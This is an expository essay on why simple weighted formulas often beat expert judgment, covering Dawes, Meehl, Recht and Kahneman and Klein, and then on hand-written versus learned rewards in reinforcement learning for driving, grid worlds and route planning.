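If any reasonable weighted sum beats human judges, it might not matter that the weights came from an expert. This doubt led Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, to write "I was wrong" about his 1971 argument that a model of the judge captures the expert's knowledge without the errors made on bad days.

To find out, he had an assistant build sums with random weights. The direction of each cue was fixed in advance, so that a higher value always counted toward the outcome, but its weight was a random positive number. They made 10,000 such sums for each set of data. On average, the random sums did about as well as the models of the judges. Dawes published the results with Bernard Corrigan in 1974, and his 1979 paper sets them out in a table of validities:

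| Prediction | Cases | Cues | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 90 | 10 | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 90 | 10 | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
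| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | 180 | 3 | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

The first row is Goldberg's study. The second and third rows concern the same 90 graduate students, so the table's five rows cover four sets of outcomes. In the last row, experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and shade of gray, and people learned to estimate that value by trial and error.

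In all five rows, equal weights beat the judges, the models of the judges and the average random sum. The last of these is mathematically guaranteed. Averaging thousands of randomly weighted sums evens out the weights and gives an equally weighted sum. The average of many imperfect predictors is more accurate than those predictors are on average, because their errors partly cancel. The average of Goldberg's 29 clinicians beat the typical clinician for the same reason.

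The most striking contrast in the table, between the Oregon admissions committee's .19 and the .48 for equal weights, also has the weakest support. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. With 23 cases, a 95% confidence interval around .19 runs from about −.24 to .56. The committee had also judged all the students good enough to admit, which leaves less variation for its ratings to predict. The evidence in the other rows is stronger. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none of the 80 Illinois students did, so the averages do not include a large group of excellent judges.

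Random weights do well because sums with quite different weights put cases in much the same order. Take two standardized cues, X and Y, whose correlation with each other is r. One committee counts X double and uses 2X + Y. Another counts Y double and uses X + 2Y. Each standardized cue has a variance of 1, and their covariance is r, so:

- the variance of 2X + Y is 4 + 1 + 4r = 5 + 4r, and the variance of X + 2Y is the same
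- the covariance of the two sums is 2 + 4r + r + 2 = 4 + 5r
- the correlation between the two sums is therefore (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r)

If the cues are unrelated (r = 0), the correlation between the committees' scores is 4/5, or .80. If r is .5, it is 6.5/7, or about .93. The committees' rankings are very similar even though each gives twice as much weight to a different cue. They agree less if the cues are negatively correlated, and at r = −.5 the correlation between their scores is only .50.

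The validity of any weighted sum equals the validity of the best sum multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose the best sum is 2X + Y, with a validity of .60. If a committee reverses the weights and uses X + 2Y, its formula has a validity of .48 when the cues are unrelated and .56 when they correlate at .5. Equal weights, which are closer to the best ones, give .57 and .59 in the same two cases.

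Samuel Wilks pointed out in 1938 that different weighted sums of the same cues correlate highly. If you plot accuracy against the weights, the top of the curve is nearly level, because the added error grows with the square of the mistake in the weights. Dawes called this a "flat maximum", a name he borrowed from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. In his example, a single cue has a correlation of .71 with the outcome, and the average squared error of the best prediction is .50. Misjudging the correlation by .1 raises the error only to .51, and misjudging it by .3 raises it to about .59.

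The last row of the table shows the same thing in a case simple enough to calculate. The three features of the ellipses were equally important and uncorrelated. With three such cues, scores from random positive weights correlate .87 on average with scores from equal weights. Multiplying this by the .97 validity of equal weights gives .84, which is what Dawes found.

The ellipses also show that adding up cues can work even when the true relation is not a sum. The experimenters computed each value by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the three products, so the effect of size depended on shape and shade. An equally weighted sum still correlated .97 with the true values, because more of each feature always meant a higher value, whatever the other two were. Dawes calls such cues conditionally monotone and thinks most cues in these studies are of this kind. For example, applicants with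 higher test scores are likely to do better in graduate school, no matter how they do on everything else.

Noisy measurement makes a sum fit even better. Suppose students succeed only if their ability and motivation are both above some threshold. With perfect measurements, the best rule would be a pair of cut-offs rather than a sum. But if the tests are unreliable, a student who scores just below one cut-off may really be above it, and a very high score on the other test makes success more likely. The boundary between success and failure then changes from a sharp corner to a curve, and with enough noise it comes close to the straight line produced by a weighted sum.

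### Fitted weights in small samples

The flat maximum explains why equal weights perform almost as well as the best weights. But in three rows of Dawes's table, equal weights beat weights that researchers had fitted to real outcomes.

With few cases, fitted weights depend heavily on chance. Even if the cues are unrelated to the outcome, a regression with k cues and n cases will on average explain k/(n − 1) of the variance, which Dawes and colleagues use to correct for overfitting. With the 10 cues and 90 students in the Illinois data, that is 11%, equivalent to a correlation of about .34. With the 11 cues and 861 patients in the psychiatric data, it is just over 1%. On new cases, the fitted sum's correlation with the outcome accordingly fell from .69 to .57 in the Illinois data and stayed at .46 in the psychiatric data.

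Equal weights can't overfit, because there is nothing to fit once someone has chosen the cues and their directions. But they are usually not the best weights, and the error this causes stays the same however many cases there are. The error from fitting weights shrinks as the data grow, so equal weights tend to predict better than fitted ones until there are many cases.

Based on several computer simulations, Dawes put the point at which fitted weights overtake equal weights as high as 15 or 20 cases per cue. A formula with 10 cues would then need 150 to 200 recorded outcomes before fitting was worthwhile. The Illinois data had 9 students per cue, and equal weights did slightly better than fitted weights, at .60 against .57. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per cue, and fitted weights did better, at .46 against .34. That difference is about as large as the gap between equal weights and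 the least accurate third of the clinicians.

The Oregon data fit the rule less neatly. The sample had 37 students per cue, or about 18 in the half used for fitting, which is within Dawes's range. Yet equal weights predicted better, by .48 to .38. Chance could explain a gap this size in so small a group. Dawes also notes that the crossover depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the cues relate to one another. When the cues predict only weakly, chance affects the fitted weights more, so it takes more cases to find good ones.

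A model of the judge is easier to fit than a model of the outcome. A weighted sum fit the clinicians' ratings much better than it fit the diagnoses (.77 against .46), so fewer cases are needed to estimate the weights. Ratings are also quicker to collect than outcomes. But in all five rows of the table, the model of the judge did worse than equal weights.

### Choosing the cues and their direction

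In the psychiatric data, equal weights did badly when applied to all 11 MMPI scores but very well when applied to a good selection of them. Goldberg reports the results of a formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, all with the same weight, which he had derived from data in an earlier study. Its validity was .44, almost as good as the .46 of a regression on all 11 scores. This suggests that the regression was useful mostly for finding which scores to use and whether to add or subtract them.

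In most of the studies, an expert rather than a regression had chosen the cues. Dawes argues that people are much better at choosing and recording information than at combining it. He compares them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker experts but know which ones to look at.

His best evidence is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. Pathologists rated a slide of each patient's tissue on nine features they considered relevant, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient had lived. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A weighted sum of the nine features, which Einhorn fitted on some patients and tested on others, did predict survival,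 though only modestly. The pathologists had therefore recorded useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

Greater consistency could not have improved these overall ratings. Kaufmann and Wittmann's review includes three of Einhorn's pathologists, and models of the pathologists' ratings did no better than the ratings themselves. When a judge's weights are unrelated to the outcome, G is close to zero, and applying them consistently does not help. Einhorn needed the survival times to find weights that worked. The study therefore supports the claim that experts know what to look for, but gives less support to the claim that they know how each feature bears on the outcome.

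Getting a cue's direction right matters far more than getting its weight right. If four uncorrelated cues each correlate .30 with the outcome, their equally weighted sum has a validity of .60. Giving one cue the wrong sign halves that to .30. In the earlier example, swapping the weights of two cues reduced validity by at most a fifth.

When it is obvious whether each cue should count for or against an outcome, a very crude formula can work. Dawes and a colleague predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. In a Missouri study, only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In a later sample of 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated .40 with their self-rated happiness, although neither frequency alone was a significant predictor.

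Equal weights can also help when people agree on what matters but not on how much. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said the bullets caused worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities of a bullet mattered, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each one. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one in use and was also less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. The weights had limited influence because any sensible set would have picked one of the same eight bullets. Every other bullet was worse overall than some alternative.

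In his LessWrong post *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, Stuart Armstrong attributes most of the success of crude weights to the experts who chose the cues beforehand. In his view, they pick cues that are relevant, about equally important and often correlated with one another, and equal weights are bound to do well under those conditions.

According to one reply, selection can't be what makes the method work. If most of the cues were irrelevant, some would get a weight of +1 and others −1 more or less at random, so their effects would cancel on average and the relevant cues would still come through. Armstrong answers that irrelevant cues would seriously degrade the signal, and the arithmetic supports him. Irrelevant cues cancel on average across many cases, but they add noise to each one. Adding 12 irrelevant cues to the four relevant ones above cuts the validity of the sum from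 .60 to .30. The decline is gradual, as claimed in the reply, but it is enough to put the formula behind the inconsistent judge in the first example, whose validity was .38.

Another commenter calculated how well equal weights do when the experts get only the directions right. If there are many uncorrelated cues whose true weights vary at random, so that some matter a great deal and others hardly at all, the correlation between the equally weighted sum and the best one is √(2/π), or about .80, however many cues there are. The explanation requires only that equal weights come close to the best ones, though the commenter thought it failed because .80 is less than 1. In Dawes's table, equal weights achieved 74% of the validity of the best weights in the psychiatric data, 87% to 89% in the student data and 100% for the ellipses. Knowing the directions might therefore explain most of their success,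 and the similar importance of the cues and the correlations between them might explain the rest.

Other commenters ask why anyone would still use equal weights when a computer can fit better ones in seconds. Armstrong answers that equal weights are useful in a new field that has experts but little data, which is also where fitted weights are least reliable. One commenter who works with data scientists says they already put most of their thought into choosing the cues and leave the weights to standard software.

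One reply also complains of "huge selection bias" in the evidence, which is a fair criticism of Dawes's table. The table has only four sets of outcomes, and in each, someone had already picked cues likely to matter. Psychologists designed the MMPI's scales to detect mental illness, and admissions offices collect grades and test scores because they expect them to predict success. The table can't show how equal weights would do in a field where nobody yet knows what to measure.

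## The case for expert judgment

Studies that compare experts with formulas score both by their average performance over many cases. Recht argues that this choice almost guarantees that the formulas win, and calls the contest a rigged game.

### Averages and the best prediction

Recht's argument adapts a standard proof from decision theory. Suppose a parole board knows two things about each of 100 prisoners: whether he has a previous conviction and whether a job is waiting for him. A forecaster gives each man a probability p of violating parole. Later, y is 1 if he violated it and 0 if he didn't. A scoring function S(p, y), which everyone agreed on beforehand, turns each prediction into a number, and the forecaster's result is the average over all N men:

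S_avg = (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Since the forecaster may use only the two cues, men with the same cues must get the same prediction. They can therefore go into one group. Let x stand for a combination of cues, n_x for the number of men who have it, and q_x for the share of those men who violated parole. The average becomes

S_avg = Σ (n_x/N) · [q_x · S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) · S(p_x, 0)]

Each group has its own bracket and its own prediction p_x, so choosing the best prediction for each group separately gives the best overall result. The bracket contains only one fact about the men, q_x, which is the outcome rate in their group. The best prediction therefore depends only on that rate, whatever the scoring function.

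The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared error (p − y)². It is a penalty, so lower is better. With this score, the bracket simplifies to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part. The second part is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the outcome rate. In the table below, the number in brackets is the average penalty for the group. The board member overestimates the risk in every group. The simple count predicts 0 for a man with no unfavourable cues, 0.5 for a man with one and 1 for a man with both.

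| Group | Men | Violated parole | Outcome rate | Board member | Simple count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conviction, job | 40 | 4 | 0.10 (0.09) | 0.20 (0.10) | 0 (0.10) |
| No conviction, no job | 20 | 6 | 0.30 (0.21) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.25) |
| Conviction, job | 20 | 8 | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.25) |
| Conviction, no job | 20 | 14 | 0.70 (0.21) | 0.90 (0.25) | 1 (0.30) |
| Average penalty | | | 0.168 | 0.190 | 0.200 |

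No predictions based on these two cues can score better than 0.168. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people agree on how to measure success, that measure determines the best procedure.

If the board uses a different measure, it should follow a different procedure. If it counts correct yes-or-no predictions, it should predict a violation only in the last group, where the violation rate is above one half. If it thinks a wrongly predicted success is three times as bad as a wrongly predicted violation, it should predict a violation in every group with a rate above one quarter, which is all but the first.

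The choice of cut-off also explains why accounts of Burgess's parole study disagree. Recht reports that the formula was right for 86% of the successes it predicted and 51% of the failures, which fits a cut-off of ten points. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes extracts from Meehl's 1954 book that give 76% and 69%, which fits a cut-off of seven. The lower cut-off probably explains why Grove and Meehl rated the psychiatrists slightly better than the formula at predicting success.

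Recht's proof explains why some statistical rule must be best on average, but not why the rules in the older studies won. The best rule in the proof is built from the very outcomes it predicts. In practice, people have to estimate the outcome rate for each group of cases with the same cues from earlier cases, which works only if there are enough of them and the new cases are similar. Burgess had 21 items and 3,000 men. If each item is a yes-or-no cue, there are more than two million possible groups. Most of the men would have been alone in their group, so its outcome rate would have been either 0 or 1, and the "best prediction" would have been whatever the man went on to do.

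A usable formula therefore has to take shortcuts, such as adding up points, and the proof does not guarantee that a shortcut will beat a person. In the table, the simple count does slightly worse than the board member. Only the best rule is more accurate "almost by definition", though Recht says this of statistical rules in general. Equal and even random weights beat trained judges in Dawes's data because the judges were inconsistent, changing the weights made little difference to the sums, and someone had chosen good cues. The result could have been different with other judges or data.

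The proof also assumes that the expert and the formula have only the recorded cues, which rules out an expert who can distinguish between men with the same cues. Of the 20 men with a conviction and a job, 8 violated parole. An expert who could tell those 8 from the other 12 would cut the group's penalty from 0.24 to zero.

### The questions Meehl's claim covers

Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide if the hospital sends him home. The expert and the formula must work from the same machine-readable facts, and the claim covers only how well each does on average.

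Requiring machine-readable facts excludes far fewer questions than it used to. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl still described computers as barely able to recognize printed characters, whereas language models can now process a patient's detailed health records. Many questions are still excluded because they don't have a short list of possible answers. Developers of AI assistants get around this by asking which of two answers is better, which turns an open-ended question into one with two possible outcomes.

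Critics have found judging by averages the hardest condition to accept. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he will either reoffend or not, and the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, replying to arguments of this kind in 1952, wrote that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past experience is no guide to treatment either.

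Grove and Meehl answer with a thought experiment. A dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and offers a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with one bullet and the other with five. There are no repeated plays to average over, but everyone would agree that the choice matters.

They concede that one person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Meehl's chance of dying within a year started at the rate for white men aged 75, rose when an actuary added his damaged heart valve, and fell when the actuary added his daily five-mile walk. Each rate is correct for its group. In Recht's proof, somebody has already chosen each person's group by deciding which cues to record.

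### Understanding and prediction

In 1970 the psychologist Robert Holt distinguished understanding a patient from predicting what the patient will do, and doubted that predicting matters much in a clinician's work. A therapist might spend months working out why a patient keeps quitting jobs, and little of that work would involve forecasts that anyone could score.

Dawes replied that understanding is not the same as prediction but should bring some ability to predict, so a correct account of a patient ought to improve the clinician's forecasts. Grove and Meehl were harsher and called the objection immoral, because patients and taxpayers pay clinicians to make good decisions. In their view, the studies tested exactly whether understanding leads to better decisions.

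Grove and Meehl also explain why a causal account of a person might help so little. To predict from one, a clinician needs a well-supported theory, access to the facts that the theory requires, and accurate ways to measure them. Astronomers have all of these, but Grove and Meehl think that no social science has any of them. The clinician also has to guess which events, such as a divorce or a new job, will happen to the patient. A formula fitted to past cases requires no such guesses, because the recorded outcomes already include the average effect of these events.

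These replies answer a clinician who claims to predict what a patient will do. They don't show that a formula could do the therapist's other work, such as deciding what to ask or noticing that the patient sought help for the wrong problem. Meehl's claim never covered such open-ended work, so Holt's objection limits what the studies apply to but doesn't change their results.

Some clinicians also object that their aim is to change behaviour rather than predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. That is true, but the clinician has to predict what would happen under each treatment, and a formula fitted to past records may not show that. The notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) credits the legal scholar Sonja Starr with this point about sentencing. The chance that someone will reoffend under present conditions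 differs from the chance that they will reoffend after a given sentence. A formula might correctly rate addicts as high risk without showing whether prison or treatment would lower that risk. Judges may not know either, but a study that compares how well judges and formulas predict reoffending can't show which would choose the better sentence.

### When intuition can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) looked for where their views differed and found that they mostly agreed.

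Kahneman's scepticism began in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he remained just as confident in his judgment of the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

Klein first studied commanders of firefighting crews. He and his colleagues expected them to choose between two plans, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognized the kind of fire they were facing, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. In a later study, other researchers interviewed nurses who could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't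 explain how they knew, but they identified a range of signs when the researchers took them through particular cases. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Kahneman and Klein treat such intuition as recognition, no more mysterious than noticing that a friend looks tired. Such intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out what the sign meant. Stock pickers lack the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any useful public information. Political forecasters lack it too. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

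Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

These conditions give critics of the older studies their best argument. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop real expertise. His list of those that do includes livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. His second list, of those that perform poorly, includes clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors. The professions on the second list are much the same as those psychologists had compared with formulas. Doctors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some tasks and not at others. This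 fits their better results in the review of diagnostic rules by Sanders and colleagues.

But skilled experts would not necessarily beat a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and compare them with less capable people in the same job. Researchers in Meehl's tradition compare experts with a formula. Someone can outperform less capable colleagues and still do worse than a formula. The fire commanders and nurses did outperform such colleagues, but their results don't show how they would have compared with a formula.

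A regular environment with quick feedback also helps people build good formulas. Chess meets both conditions, and computers now play it far better than any master. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to have a clear advantage when outcomes are either very hard or very easy to predict. People miss weak cues or apply them inconsistently. Their attention also lapses occasionally when cues are almost perfect, and in such settings automation can replace them, as it has on driverless airport trains.

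The case for expert judgment is therefore strongest where people can learn the cues but nobody can yet build a formula. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs an adequate list of cues, an outcome that someone can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. A fire commander's decisions probably don't meet several of these requirements. The nurses' judgments lacked an adequate list of cues until researchers wrote the signs down. A follow-up project confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. A formula could presumably use them too.

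### The charge that researchers tested the wrong experts

A university vice-president once told Dawes that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. Dawes calls this arguing from a vacuum, because the critic imagines better experts without producing any or giving a reason why they would do better. By 1979, critics had had 25 years to find such experts. None of Goldberg's 29 clinicians had beaten the fitted formula.

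Meehl had raised the same doubt about his own evidence. In the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he complains that too little was known about the clinicians' skill and that only five of the studies gave separate results for each clinician. But he also saw a problem with letting the best clinician represent the rest, since the best in a single study may just have been the luckiest. In one study he described, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-cue equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins that chance could explain. Researchers would have had to test those three again on new students to find out whether they were really better.

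Kahneman and Klein give the reason Dawes asked for, which is that experts with reliable cues and prompt feedback should do better than those in most of the studies. But feedback alone is not enough. Grove and Meehl cite a 1965 experiment in which Goldberg told judges immediately whether each of 861 diagnoses was right. The judges were still much less accurate than a short formula with equal weights. The MMPI scores they worked from were only weakly related to the diagnosis, so even this much practice could not make them skilled.

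### Keeping score of special insight

An expert can always say that a case is different, for instance because of a rare fact outside the formula or because the expert is surer than usual. Meehl's reply was to record those occasions and count how often the expert turns out to be right. If the expert is right less often than the formula, people should ignore the expert's claim, and so "always the actuary will have the final word". In a small test of this, the study of the 14 counsellors, those who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the equation, although the difference was only borderline significant.

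Meehl's test is fair to experts because they can win it. A hospital could log every alarm a nurse raises and compare it with the later blood test. It could not rely on the nurse's confidence instead, since Kahneman and Klein find that people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one.

The test takes a long time when an expert makes few such claims. Someone who guesses at random between two equally likely outcomes has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, so seven successes in ten are only weak evidence of skill. The test also relies on an average, so it can't persuade someone who rejects averages.

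### What formulas cost

Recht accepts that formulas predict well but objects to what happens when institutions use too many of them. Professionals may lose their expertise if they constantly defer to an app. Having to make one decision after another in a computerized system can exhaust them, and the boredom of following rules all day can make them careless. Recht cites Klein's work for these effects but doesn't estimate their size, so they are hard to weigh against a gain in accuracy. The benefits of formulas are clear in some areas, such as personal loans, where Kahneman and Klein say they have made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper.

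Recht is also concerned that an institution has to reshape a decision before a formula can make it. The institution must turn the facts into data and limit the result to a few outcomes, which leaves out anything that doesn't fit. A family doctor or a trial judge may consider benefits to a person that aren't in any record. Recht thinks people should be careful about removing that discretion, because the people a decision affects care more about their own case than about the average.

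Dawes thought that discretion could be less ethical than a formula. He once overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview. He argued that an interview would not have told the university what she was like either, whereas her grades summed up three and a half years of work. He also thought exceptions could be unfair to other applicants. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* adds that a formula, unlike a judge's reasoning, is explicit and public, so citizens can dispute and improve it.

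People can correct a formula only if some of them still understand the decisions well enough to see what it gets wrong. Kahneman and Klein say that humans must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, partly because conditions change. But they also cite evidence of automation bias, in which people become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge.

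## The case for learning a reward and the case for writing one

Formulas can predict grades or diagnoses better than experts do, and how their weights were chosen has often made little difference. Hand-set rewards for AI systems have a worse record, which is the main argument for learning rewards instead.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examines ten of them closely. Nine of those ten left out details of the task, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for them.

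Their simplest test compares a car that drives normally and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. Nine of the ten papers had a reward function that could score both cases, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

For example, suppose a reward gives up to 100 points for progress, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 30 for a crash. The parked car scores 0, and the car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20.

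A penalty above 50 would put the two trips in the right order, but the reward could still be far too tolerant of crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed and C is the crash penalty, this happens when

100p + (1 − p)(50 − C) = 0

With a penalty of 250, p is 2/3, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than two trips for every crash. On a 10 km route, that threshold is one crash every 25 km. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the engineer would have to raise the penalty to 1,000,000.

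Knox and colleagues compared the results with American crash statistics. Under all nine rewards, driving worse than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would count as acceptable. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply. But the weights in the other eight were not close to right in any sense, so the flat maximum doesn't justify them.

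The low penalties for crashing may have had a practical purpose, because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting with a car that can already drive fairly well.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 rewards gave points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning, but the hints are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

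### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the system drove acceptably. This is normal practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward.

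Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

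An easy correct answer was to give one point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants added hints. More than half (53%) submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout of the grid, where the behaviour with the highest score was not the best way to avoid hunger.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but together they give the highest score to an agent that drinks forever and never eats. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 points on nearly every step, about 60 in total. An agent that goes to find food will eventually become thirsty and lose points all the way back to the water. Most participants (83%) had judged how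 good each state was by itself, and only 30% remarked on how points accumulate over time.

Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. They then changed only how much the agent values future points and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was only .07.

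This was a toy task, and the participants had only an hour. The study is also weaker evidence against writing rewards than it first appears, because the correct answer was a written reward, and most participants would have done better if they had written a shorter one.

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a simulated robot on it, examines the result and revises the code. Such rewards typically score far better than those written by people. Most are still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. But a person still has to choose the measure of success that guides the revisions.

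### Inferring weights from what people do

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper described a different approach, inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For instance, if every action earns zero points, any behaviour is optimal.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a way around this problem for linear rewards. The score of a car trip under such a reward depends only on the trip's totals, such as its minutes, dollars and hard brakings. If a system's trips have the same average totals as a person's, the system does as well as the person under any set of weights, including the person's true weights, even if nobody knows them.

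Many later methods assume that people usually choose high-scoring trips but not always, with probabilities proportional to e^(score). In the example from the first section, the slow trip takes 30 minutes, costs 4 dollars and has one hard braking, and the fast trip takes 24 minutes, costs 6 dollars and has two. If the procedure starts with penalties of 0.1 per minute, 0.2 per dollar and 1 per hard braking, the slow trip scores −4.8 and the fast one −5.6. Under this assumption, the driver would choose the fast trip 31% of the time, and the average trip would take 28.1 minutes, cost 4.6 dollars and have 1.3 hard brakings.

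Now suppose the driver takes the fast trip. The procedure changes each penalty as follows:

change in penalty = step size × (expected total − observed total)

The driver spent less time than expected, so the penalty for time goes up. The driver also paid more and braked harder than expected, so the other two penalties go down. With a step size of 0.1, the new penalties are 0.51, 0.06 and 0.93, and the predicted chance of choosing the fast trip rises to 88%. Over many recorded trips, the penalties stop changing when the expected totals match the drivers' actual totals.

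People may recognize what they want even when they can't demonstrate it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and used the network as the reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the people comparing the clips didn't have to demonstrate one or describe it in numbers.

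### Hand-tuned weights against learned weights

The fairest test of learned weights would keep the terms the same and change only the weights. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, came close to this with a prototype car. The car's reward function had 12 terms, such as acceleration, distance from the centre of the lane and closeness to the kerb. The researchers started with weights that an expert had tuned by hand, then adjusted them to fit recordings of a human driver.

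On a test track, the car's planned path was on average 22% closer to the human's with the learned weights than with the expert's on straight sections, but only 4% closer on curves. The comparison favoured the learned weights in two ways. The researchers fitted separate weights for straight and curved roads, whereas the expert had tuned a single set for driving in general. They also measured success by similarity to human driving, which they had fitted the weights to match. The small gain on curves suggests that the expert's weights were already close to the best there, at least by this measure.

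Google has run a much larger comparison, which *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes. The researchers counted how often the recommended route was exactly the one that a driver took. In a sample of metropolitan areas, the results for car journeys were:

| Reward | Routes matched |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-designed penalties | 42.7% |
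| Linear reward with learned weights, four methods | 42.4% to 45.5% |
| Best of the more complex learned rewards | 50.3% |

One of the four learning methods did slightly worse than the hand-designed penalties, and the best did about three percentage points better. Making the reward more complex added almost another five points. Here too, the researchers measured success by comparison with what drivers did, which the methods were also trained to match.

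Learned rewards can look better than they are if they use better information than the system they are compared with. In *How Does It Feel?* (2022), an off-road vehicle that used learned terrain costs needed fewer human interventions on three difficult courses than one with a standard navigation system. The standard system treated most ground as passable if nothing on it was taller than 1.5 metres. It did not distinguish smooth ground from rough, so better weights could hardly have steered it toward smoother ground.

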